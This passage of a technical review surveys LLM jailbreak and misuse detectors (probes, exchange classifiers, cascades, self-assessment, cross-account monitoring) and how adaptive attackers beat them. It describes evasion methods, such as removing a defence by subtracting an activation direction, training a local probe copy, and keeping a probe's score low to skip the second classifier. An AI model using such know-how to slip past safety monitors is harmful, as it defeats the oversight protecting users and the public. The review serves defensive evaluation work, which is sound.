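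Shah and colleagues got the opposite ranking for jailbreaks on most of the five open reasoning models they tested. They followed the advice of Nasr and colleagues to test each defence against attackers that adapt to it. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate 7-billion-parameter language model as the attacker. The attacker wrote a jailbreak, received the target's response and a score for how harmful that response was, and tried again. After training on 15 requests, it made 40 attempts at each of 85 new ones, and a single success counted as breaking the defence.

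| Model | Broken with no defence | Broken after text training | Broken after ACT | MMLU points lost, text training | MMLU points lost, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 31% | 0% | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 31% | 14% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 58% | 30% | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 6% | 0% | 2.4 | 5.8 |

The column for no defence also includes the 15 practice requests. ACT was at least as robust as text training on every model, but it reduced general ability more each time. On GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered the MMLU score by over five points more than text training did and gave no extra protection. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless questions about chemistry or security, which is the side effect that matters most to many operators.

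The difference between the two methods probably comes from where they act. Text training on a reasoning model has to cover hundreds or thousands of tokens of written reasoning, so the model may learn to refuse only when its reasoning leads to a refusal. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing the defended models' reasoning with the undefended models' reasoning in favour of helping. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the text-trained models complied.

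These are good results against learned attackers, but the attackers were small and had little training. Each attempt also appears to have been a single prompt, so the test doesn't cover the gradual conversations that defeated circuit breakers. ACT did much worse against prompt injection, where the text a model is processing contains malicious instructions. Attackers trained for that task, with eight attempts each, succeeded on anywhere from 37% to nearly all of the test cases, depending on the model.

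Shah and colleagues didn't test attacks that use the weights to search for a jailbreak, but one of their experiments suggests that ACT would be easy to remove from an open model. They averaged the difference between Qwen3-8B's activations with and without ACT to get a single direction. Subtracting a large enough multiple of this direction from the defended model's activations cut its refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from about 96% to 1%.

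## Testing each placement against attackers who adapt

Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker for each defence they tested. Most tests of detectors are easier to pass because no attacker gets a chance to react. The testers collect jailbreaks, run the detector on them once and report how many it catches.

An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular detector. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) call an attack adaptive only if the attacker consults the detector, or a copy of it, while preparing the attack. Someone who rewords a lemonade question each time the model refuses is adapting to the model but not to the detector. Kramár and colleagues describe the stories they used to test their Gemini probes as adaptive red-teaming, but the stories don't meet this definition because a model wrote each one without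 feedback from any detector.

### Why a clean result on a fixed set proves little

Suppose one detector lets through one jailbreak in every 1,000 and a better one lets through one in every 2,000. A tester tries 520 jailbreaks, as many prompts as there are in AdvBench, a well-known benchmark. The worse detector has a 59% chance of catching them all and the better one has a 77% chance, so a perfect score hardly helps the tester to tell them apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the general formula for how much a clean result should change the odds that a system is the worse of two kinds:

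$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_{\text{worse}}}{1-p_{\text{better}}}\right)^n$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and each $p$ is the share that gets through. In the example, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77. If the tester initially considered the two kinds equally likely, a clean result lowers the probability of the worse kind from 50% to about 44%. The same benchmark is much more informative about common failures. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would lower that probability from 50% to about 7%.

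Attackers make the problem worse because they can try more than 520 prompts and adapt as they go. A detector that lets through one jailbreak in 100,000 has a 99.5% chance of catching all 520 in the benchmark. Someone who made 500,000 random attempts would expect about five to get through, and someone who learned from each attempt would probably need far fewer attempts.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

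A failed adaptive campaign can be much better evidence that a system is strong than a benchmark with no failures. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails once, the odds that the system is strong rise ninefold. In the example with failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to match that. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and nobody knows the rates for real campaigns.

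An attack campaign that breaks nearly every system can show that a detector is breakable, but it doesn't help an operator choose between two detectors. To rank them, testers have to measure how much effort each one takes to break.

### A procedure for comparing detectors

Attack success rates from different studies usually can't answer the question of which detector is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare the problem to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one. The numbers may be accurate, but they measure different things. For a fair comparison, testers could proceed as follows:

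1. State the attacker's access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only a system's output, those who also see its scores, and those who have its weights. Detectors need a further, weaker level, for attackers who never learn what the deployed detector decided but can build a similar one at home.
2. State the budget in queries, money, time and skill, and say whether the operator bans accounts during the test.
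3. Set every detector to the same false positive rate on the same harmless traffic, then leave the thresholds alone. A good AUC is no substitute. An ordinary probe that Aremu and colleagues tested had an AUC of 87% on one family of jailbreaks, yet missed 86% of them at a false positive rate of 1%.
4. Keep the guarded model and the forbidden questions the same, and let attackers adapt to each detector separately. They should also try attacks that ignore the detector, since an attacker is free to use whichever works better.
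5. Grade the answers with a rubric. If an unguarded lemonade recipe contains ten useful details, the testers might require a jailbroken answer to contain at least five. They should check a sample by hand, because attacks can fool automated graders too.
6. Report the number of attempts and successes, with a range of uncertainty. The report should also give the number of tries per question. If each try has an independent 5% chance of working, 40 tries give an 87% chance of at least one success.

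Tests should include human attackers. Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selection of defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because there were many of them and only one had to succeed in each scenario.

### Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to following this procedure across several placements. They paid people to attack four systems in turn. The first used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response, while the other three judged the response together with its prompt. Of those three, the first used a single exchange classifier, the next used a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the last used a cascade with a probe as its first stage.

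The team counts a jailbreak as a serious vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table gives the counts and the 95% intervals calculated from them.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
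| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals assume that serious vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per query. The chance of finding exactly $k$ in $n$ queries then follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda n}(\lambda n)^k}{k!}$$

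Each interval contains the rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. All four intervals include the rates between 10.0 and 20.5 per million, so the systems could be equally strong, but the counts don't show that they are.

Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so it's worth comparing the first system with the last directly. Testers found 14 serious vulnerabilities in the two together, and the last system received 22% of the queries. If the two were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 would have a 22% chance of belonging to the last system. The chance that it would have at most one is:

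$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

A result this favourable to the last system would happen by chance about 15% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5% before they call a difference established. The campaign was too small to give a clear answer, since even finding no vulnerabilities in the last system would only have lowered the figure to about 4%. The same calculation gives about 25% for the exchange classifier compared with the separate classifiers.

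Together, the last three systems had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, the chance of a gap at least this large in favour of the three systems would be about 4.5%. This is modest evidence for judging the answer together with its prompt, and it's weaker than the 4.5% suggests because the systems were grouped after the results were known. One tester may also find several related jailbreaks, so the vulnerabilities probably aren't independent and the uncertainty is larger.

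The campaigns also differed in ways that the statistics can't correct. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 and reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The smaller rewards may have discouraged testers from submitting attacks that answered six of the eight, which would make the later systems look stronger. But Anthropic also gave the testers practice questions with rubrics, which would make the later systems easier to attack.

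The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to affect the comparison between the first two systems much, because in earlier work the classifiers mattered more than the model. Refusal rates on real traffic, in the table's order, were 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050%. The separate classifiers did worst despite refusing the most, so matching the refusal rates might have put them further behind. The last system refused more than the exchange classifier, which may explain part of its lower vulnerability rate.

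The times taken to find vulnerabilities are also inconclusive. Anthropic reports that the quickest serious vulnerability in the last system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest in any other system. But testers found only one in that system, and the quickest of thirteen will usually take less time than a single find, even if the systems are equally strong.

### More skilled attackers and larger budgets

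No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak of the cascade that drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A count from a bounty programme therefore shows only how a system holds up against the people who took part, with the tools and time they had.

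An automated attack has since succeeded with no feedback except whether each attempt was flagged. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used it in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a study for AISI, to find universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's prompt classifier for GPT-5.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary of that study, reports that the attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's system, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's. The first query count is close to the 695,000 that people sent to the separate classifiers in the bounty programme. The vulnerability rate per query therefore depends heavily on what the attacker does with each query, and a rate measured with human testers can't predict how well an automated attack will do.

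Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack that had achieved this, and both have developed countermeasures. The summary also gives several reasons why the result may overstate the danger from ordinary attackers:

- The attack took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.
- Anthropic built its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have fewer queries and less time.
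- The attack on OpenAI's classifier ran on accounts that were exempt from bans. On a standard account, repeated flags would probably have led to one.

The first two points make the attack hard to copy, but they don't make it expensive to run. Most of the effort goes into working out how to do it, and later attackers could skip much of that if someone shared a working program. The institute withheld its code and some details for this reason. The point about bans is a fair objection to treating the result as a test of OpenAI's whole service. It also means that monitoring across many requests, rather than the classifier, would provide the protection.

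Developers also can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. Earlier disguises took away much of Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute's attack reduced the capabilities of three Claude models by less than 5%. The attack got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 biology prompts, depending on which model the classifier guarded. With only 25 prompts, the 95% interval for the 92% result is about 74% to 99%, but even a 74% rate would be a serious failure.

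### Whether internal state is harder to fool

All the systems in the last two attack results include classifiers that read text. Some researchers hope that a detector reading activations would be harder to fool. The argument runs as follows:

1. To write a harmful answer, a model has to represent the harmful content in its activations.
2. A detector can learn to recognise those representations.
3. So an attacker who makes the activations look harmless also stops the model from writing the harmful answer.

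If this is right, a probe has some protection that a text classifier lacks. Because a text classifier is a separate model, an attacker may be able to mislead it without making the guarded model's answer worse.

The first step is plausible, since the model computes its answer from its activations. The second is weaker, because many activations give a linear probe the same score. The earlier probe, with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and a constant of $-1$, scored the lemonade question 2.2 from the activation $(1.5, 0.2, 0.8)$. Suppose the model uses the second number for something unrelated to the recipe, such as the tone of the conversation. An attacker who raises it from 0.2 to 3.2 lowers the score to $-0.8$, a probability of 0.31. The probe then no longer flags the question at a threshold of 0.5, but the model can still write the recipe.

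*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that probes on real models usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, but that attacks designed to evade the probes could often reduce the share caught from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time.

Those attackers had the model's weights and could feed it numbers directly, as in Schwinn and Geisler's attack on circuit breakers. Attacks made of ordinary text were less successful, and the team found no universal version of them. On a harder task, writing database queries, hiding from a detector also made the model's code wrong more often. The argument may therefore hold in part for long technical answers, which need more of the model's ability. But the attackers were still finding new attacks after more than 70 rounds of retraining the probe on successful ones.

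### Text and activations under the same attack

Aremu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, with attackers who can't query the deployed detector. They set four detectors to a false positive rate of 1% and used them to monitor answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Two were guard models that read text, one was an ordinary probe, and one was a new design that depends on a secret key. The table shows the share of harmful answers each detector missed when an automated attack ignored the detectors, and when it adapted to a detector the attacker ran locally.

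| Detector | Reads | Missed, attack ignores detector | Missed, attack adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Probe with secret key | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The ordinary probe did better than both guard models until the attacker adapted, and then it did worse than either. The attacker didn't need access to the deployed probe, because training another probe on the same model tends to yield a very similar direction. This is strong evidence that reading activations isn't enough to protect a detector.

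These results are weaker evidence that probes are easier to fool than text classifiers. To attack both guard models, the attacker practised on a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, although anyone can download the exact models. The guards' miss rates fell when the attack adapted, which suggests the smaller model was a poor substitute. A more careful attacker would probably do better against the guards.

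The secret key is meant to stop attackers from building a useful copy. For each monitored layer $\ell$, the developer uses the key to pick a random direction $w_\ell$. They then fine-tune the model so that its activations $h_t^\ell$ point towards that direction when it writes harmful content and away from it otherwise. The score at token $t$ is the sum of the cosines:

$$c_t = \sum_\ell \cos(h_t^\ell, w_\ell)$$

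The detector averages these scores over the answer, giving later tokens more weight. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can train a copy with a different key, but the copy's direction will be nearly perpendicular to the original's. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013 in 3,584 dimensions, the number Qwen2.5-7B uses.

Attacks prepared against one key got past a detector with a different key 37% of the time on average. Preparing attacks against four keys at once didn't help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates got past all four, and 6 of those 16 (38%, with an interval of 18% to 61%) then got past a fifth.

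The 37% figure makes the detector look more secure than it is. The attack that ignored the detector got past it 68% of the time, and a sensible attacker would choose that one. Taking the worse result for each detector gives miss rates of 90% and 88% for the guard models, 93% for the ordinary probe and 68% for the probe with a key. The key still helps, but the probe misses most harmful answers in this test even with it. The key also lowered the model's score on a coding benchmark by 2.2 points. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the deployed detector, such as those who can see when a service blocks an answer.

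### A withdrawn result on early-answer probes

A probe might do better if it ran after the model started answering. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tested probes that read the first few tokens of the answer. On Llama, the probe caught 65% of attacks designed to avoid it, but on Mistral it caught none.

These figures can't support either side of the argument. In November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported. The difference between Llama and Mistral may come from the models, the probes or the errors.

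Mitra stands by the same paper's theoretical claim that if a defence decides whether to act by checking how closely the activations at one layer resemble harmless ones, it will miss any attack whose activations pass that check. This is true almost by definition. It is harder to show that an attacker can produce such activations and still get a useful answer, and the paper relied on its experiments to show this.

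### What attackers have achieved against each placement

The table lists the main adaptive results for each placement. It also includes the story attacks on Google's probe, the nearest equivalent to an adaptive result for a probe on prompt tokens. The models, questions, false positive rates and budgets differ between rows, so the table isn't a ranking. Nasr and colleagues tested the detectors against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. "Own copy" means the attacker had a similar detector but learned nothing from the deployed one.

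| Placement | Attacker's access to the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | Verdicts and scores | Nasr and colleagues: over 90% success against three detectors and 71% against a fourth |
| Prompt classifier | Verdicts only | UK AISI: universal jailbreak of the classifier for GPT-5 |
| Response classifier | Own copy, of a smaller guard | Aremu and colleagues: 79% to 85% of harmful answers missed |
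| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Could see blocks; human testers | Cunningham and colleagues: 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | Could see blocks; human testers | Cunningham and colleagues: 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | Verdicts only | *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*: 92% to 100% of 25 prompts got past |
| Cascade of exchange classifiers | Could see blocks; human testers | Cunningham and colleagues: 5 in 569,000 queries, plus universal jailbreaks by outside experts |
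| Probe on prompt tokens | None; not adaptive | Kramár and colleagues: 42% of story attacks missed |
| Probes on prompt or answer tokens | Full access to model and probe | *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*: share caught often fell from 100% to 0% |
| Probe during generation | Own copy | Aremu and colleagues: 93% of harmful answers missed |
| Probe with secret key | Own copy, with a different key | Aremu and colleagues: 37% missed, or 68% when the attack ignored the detector |
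| Cascade with probe | Could see blocks; human testers | Cunningham and colleagues: 1 in 198,000 queries |

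## Combining detectors and choosing a design

Attackers have got past every kind of detector in tests where they could adapt their attacks to it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI run more than one. A second detector is worth adding only if it catches attacks that the first misses.

### How much a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of jailbreaks, and the operator blocks an exchange if either one flags it. If they miss exactly the same jailbreaks, the pair still misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. Most real pairs fall somewhere between:

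$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

Here $m$ is each detector's miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $m = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the combined miss rate is 5.5%.

False alarms add up too. If each detector flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, the pair may flag up to 0.2%, so the operator has to raise both thresholds to stay at 0.1%, which causes more misses. An ensemble usually does better by combining the scores before comparing them with a threshold:

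$$z_{\text{ensemble}} = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

In an idealised case, two detectors' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and each detector alone misses 10% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent and the combined false positive rate must also be 0.1%, flagging anything that either detector flags misses about 2% of jailbreaks. Averaging the scores misses only about 0.1%, because random errors partly cancel, which allows a much lower threshold. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging misses about 2.5%, and at a correlation of 1 it misses 10%, the same as one detector alone. Real scores fit these assumptions less neatly, so the figures show the direction of the effect rather than its likely size.

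Cunningham and colleagues measured how much their detectors overlapped on the red-teaming exchanges they had used to compare them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two detectors rank the exchanges in the same order, from most to least suspicious, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers. This is a little surprising, because the probe was trained on another text classifier's scores and could easily have learned to miss the same attacks.

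The ensemble results make it less likely that the low correlation arises because one detector is noisier. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly. The team chose each pair's weights on the test set, which slightly inflates every pair's results. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the tuning probably explains little of that pair's advantage.

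These were recorded attacks, whereas an attacker who can keep trying will search for an input that evades both detectors. Such an input is still harder to find than one that evades a single detector.

### Why a cascade keeps its first stage's misses

An ensemble runs both detectors on everything. A cascade runs the costly detector only on what the cheap one escalates, so the costly detector never gets a chance to catch anything else. If the cheap detector misses a share $m_1$ of harmful exchanges, and the costly one misses a share $m_2$ of those it receives, the cascade misses

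$$m_{\text{cascade}} = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2$$

The cascade's miss rate can't be lower than the first detector's miss rate, $m_1$. If two detectors each miss 10% of jailbreaks and their misses are independent, a cascade of the two misses 19%, compared with 1% when either can block an exchange by itself.

A cascade reduces compute and false alarms by running a compute-intensive second detector only on the exchanges that a lightweight first detector escalates. Since escalating an exchange doesn't block it, the operator can set the first detector's threshold very low. Suppose the first detector misses 1% of harmful exchanges and escalates 5% of harmless ones, and the second misses 10% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 2% of the harmless ones. The cascade then misses 10.9% of harmful exchanges, slightly more than the second detector would miss alone, and has a false positive rate of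 0.1%. The second detector runs on only about one exchange in twenty.

Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers. The first screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the second, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and needed about three times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system used 5.4 times less compute than their earlier single exchange classifier. The new Haiku classifier alone would have cut compute threefold, so the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

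The smaller classifier used about 77% of the cascade's compute, because it ran on every exchange. To save much more, the team needed a first stage that used far less compute.

### Anthropic's production system

The later system uses a probe as its first stage and works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange while the model writes its answer.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the software escalates the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Otherwise the answer continues.
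3. The software combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

4. If the combined score passes a second threshold, the software stops the answer.

The system is a cascade for most traffic and an ensemble for the exchanges that look suspicious. In an ordinary cascade, the second detector's verdict replaces the first's, but here the probe's score still counts. Suppose both thresholds are 0, and a user gets the model to write a lemonade recipe with "apple" in place of "lemon". The recipe scores 3 on the probe and −0.5 on the text classifier. The combined score is $0.55 \times 3 + 0.45 \times (-0.5) = 1.425$, so the software stops the answer, although the text classifier alone would have let it through. A lemon tart recipe that scores 1 on the probe and −3 on the text classifier has a combined score of $0.55 \times 1 + 0.45 \times (-3)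 = -0.8$, so the software lets it continue.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, in which it scored exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

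Comparing the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first Constitutional Classifiers, as the team does, overstates the improvement due to the new design. The team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The production system's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

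There are two sets of figures for this work. The abstract that Cunningham and colleagues submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, describes the cascade of two text classifiers, which reduces compute 5.4-fold and has a refusal rate of 0.036%. It mentions probes only as a further experiment. The later paper describes the system with the probe. That system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier and has a refusal rate of 0.05%.

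The design's weakness is that an attacker who keeps the probe's score low never faces the text classifier. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the system, but other researchers' attacks on simpler probes suggest that a determined attacker could target the probe. The low escalation threshold helps a little, because an attack must score below the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to avoid the classifier.

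### What each design costs

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in cost with two of Google's open Gemma models. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. In their 46-layer example, that comes to

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many. If the probe reads everything and escalates 5.5% of the traffic, the average is

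$$377{,}000 + 0.055 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \approx 440{,}000{,}000$$

operations per token. The table applies the same sizes to the other designs.

| Design | Average operations per token | Relative to the small classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on everything | 8 billion | 100% |
| Classifier a third the size on everything, small classifier on 10% | about 3.5 billion | 43% |
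| Probe on everything, small classifier on 5.5% | about 0.44 billion | 5.5% |
| Probe alone | 0.0004 billion | 0.005% |

By this estimate, replacing the smaller text classifier with a probe cuts a cascade's compute to about one-eighth, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for their real systems.

The probe accounts for less than 0.1% of the cost in the third row. Making it ten times as large would hardly change the total, while halving the escalation rate would nearly halve the total. An operator should therefore be willing to spend more on a probe that escalates less often.

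The calculation assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. The classifier has to read each escalated exchange from the start, including any long documents in the prompt. If these exchanges are twice as long as average, the classifier reads 11% of all tokens and the compute required doubles. Users also have to wait while the classifier reads the earlier text, unless the software keeps showing them an answer already flagged as suspicious.

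### Google's cascade for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues designed a cascade that uses two thresholds on the probe's score:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if the score is at most } \tau_1 \\ \text{ask Gemini} & \text{if the score is between } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if the score is at least } \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

If lemonade were forbidden and the thresholds were −2 and 3, a plain request for a lemonade recipe, scoring 4, would be flagged immediately. A question about hiking, scoring −6, would pass, and a question about lemon tart, scoring 0.5, would go to a prompted Gemini model. Google's system therefore blocks some exchanges on the probe's score alone, which Anthropic's never does. Google's approach avoids running a second check on obvious attacks, but it leaves no chance to correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

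A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and cost roughly one-fiftieth as much. The error was lowest when 8% of the prompts were sent to Flash. The cost and the 8% figure probably come from different thresholds, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about 8% as much as sending them all, unless those prompts were much shorter than average.

Beyond that point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. Flash must therefore have misclassified some prompts that the probe had classified correctly with high confidence, which is further evidence that a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes. Pairing the probe with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every cost, even when the team excluded the cost of Pro's reasoning.

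The reduction in error compared with Flash alone is less certain than the saving. Flash had a weighted error of 2.0% and the selected probe 2.6%, so there was little room to improve, and the error bars for most of the cascades overlap. The cascade checks only prompts. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

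Anthropic has also added a check that uses the guarded model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's responses, software adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude's assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and includes a one-sentence explanation.

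The check has the context of an exchange classifier and the ability of a frontier model, but it takes far less computation than sending the conversation to a second model of that size. The system has already stored its computation on the conversation, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the check adds less than 2% to the computation.

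On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count jailbreaks that both missed, and the true miss rate could be higher.

Claude learned the task first by imitating assessments from the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate labels. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic left all examples of fraud or cyberattacks out of the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many of them in testing. The share of violations caught at a 1% false positive rate also rose with model size, from about 16% to 96% across four sizes. If that trend continues, this check will improve with each new model, whereas a separate small classifier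 needs its own upgrades.

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a model judging its own conversation is the same model the jailbreak has just fooled, so its errors as an assistant and as a judge may be highly correlated. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the persona or story that fooled the main model hasn't necessarily affected it.

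The results partly support this objection. 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened lowered their success rate only from 79% to 54%. But Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that their other methods had missed. So its errors differ enough from those of Anthropic's other detectors to make it a useful addition, though it would be a poor replacement.

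Anthropic therefore runs the detector in the background. Attackers can't see its flags, so they can't use them to work out which wording to change, as they could if it blocked them live. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and passes accounts with many serious ones to the safety team. 凤凰网 reports that this led the team to one customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and to a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams.

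### Looking for patterns across requests

A 1% false positive rate is too high for blocking, but a detector with that rate becomes far more useful when its flags are grouped by account. An account that sends 100 harmless exchanges in a day would get one false alarm on average, and if errors were independent, its chance of getting ten or more would be less than one in ten million. An account with ten flags in a day is therefore worth reviewing. But errors aren't really independent, and a security company may get ten false alarms every day, so it's better to compare each account with its own history and with similar accounts.

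Grouping requests can also reveal attacks whose separate steps look harmless. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A detector that judged each request separately could have missed much of this activity.

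*Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that finds patterns across many conversations while protecting users' privacy. The system led the company to ban a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines, and it showed where existing classifiers flagged too much or too little.

Monitoring across requests reduces privacy because it requires storing conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the company introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Many customers objected, particularly in regulated industries. Some have rules about who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports, and some would have had to notify their own clients and change their contracts.

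Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts and encrypt them with their own keys. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They report any pattern they find to the customer's security team. Pogorelec says that the report contains no prompts or responses, that Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't train models or classifiers on them.

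This arrangement suits an employer worried about a stolen password or an agent that exceeds its instructions. It offers less protection against a customer who is planning an attack, since the warning goes to that customer. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting the service to eligible organisations. The arrangement also removes a source of training examples. Amazon and Google run the safeguards for customers on their own platforms, so an attacker could keep any single operator from seeing the whole pattern by spreading a task over several platforms.

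### A customer using an API

A company that builds a cooking assistant on another company's model through an API can read only the text that passes through its own software. The model provider's detectors cover dangers such as weapons, but they won't enforce the company's own rules, like a ban on lemonade recipes.

The company should start with an exchange classifier made from an ordinary language model and a written policy. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* reports relatively good results from a general model with a basic prompt, so the company doesn't need thousands of labelled examples to begin. It can run the classifier silently for a few weeks, read what it flags and set the threshold on its own traffic. If the cost is too high, it can add a small guard model as a first stage, but only after checking how many harmful exchanges that model would fail to escalate.

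The company may first learn of failures from a complaint, a screenshot on social media or a warning from the provider. It shouldn't rely on the provider to find them, because O'Shei points out that a provider's self-assessment gives a customer's compliance team no independent check. Reading random exchanges won't reveal much either, because if 100 in every million are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one. It's more efficient to send known forbidden requests through the live product every week and count how many get answers.

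### A company hosting an open-weight model

A company that runs an open-weight model for paying users can read everything, including activations and any written reasoning. But no outside model provider runs a second set of detectors, so anything the company's own detectors miss reaches the user.

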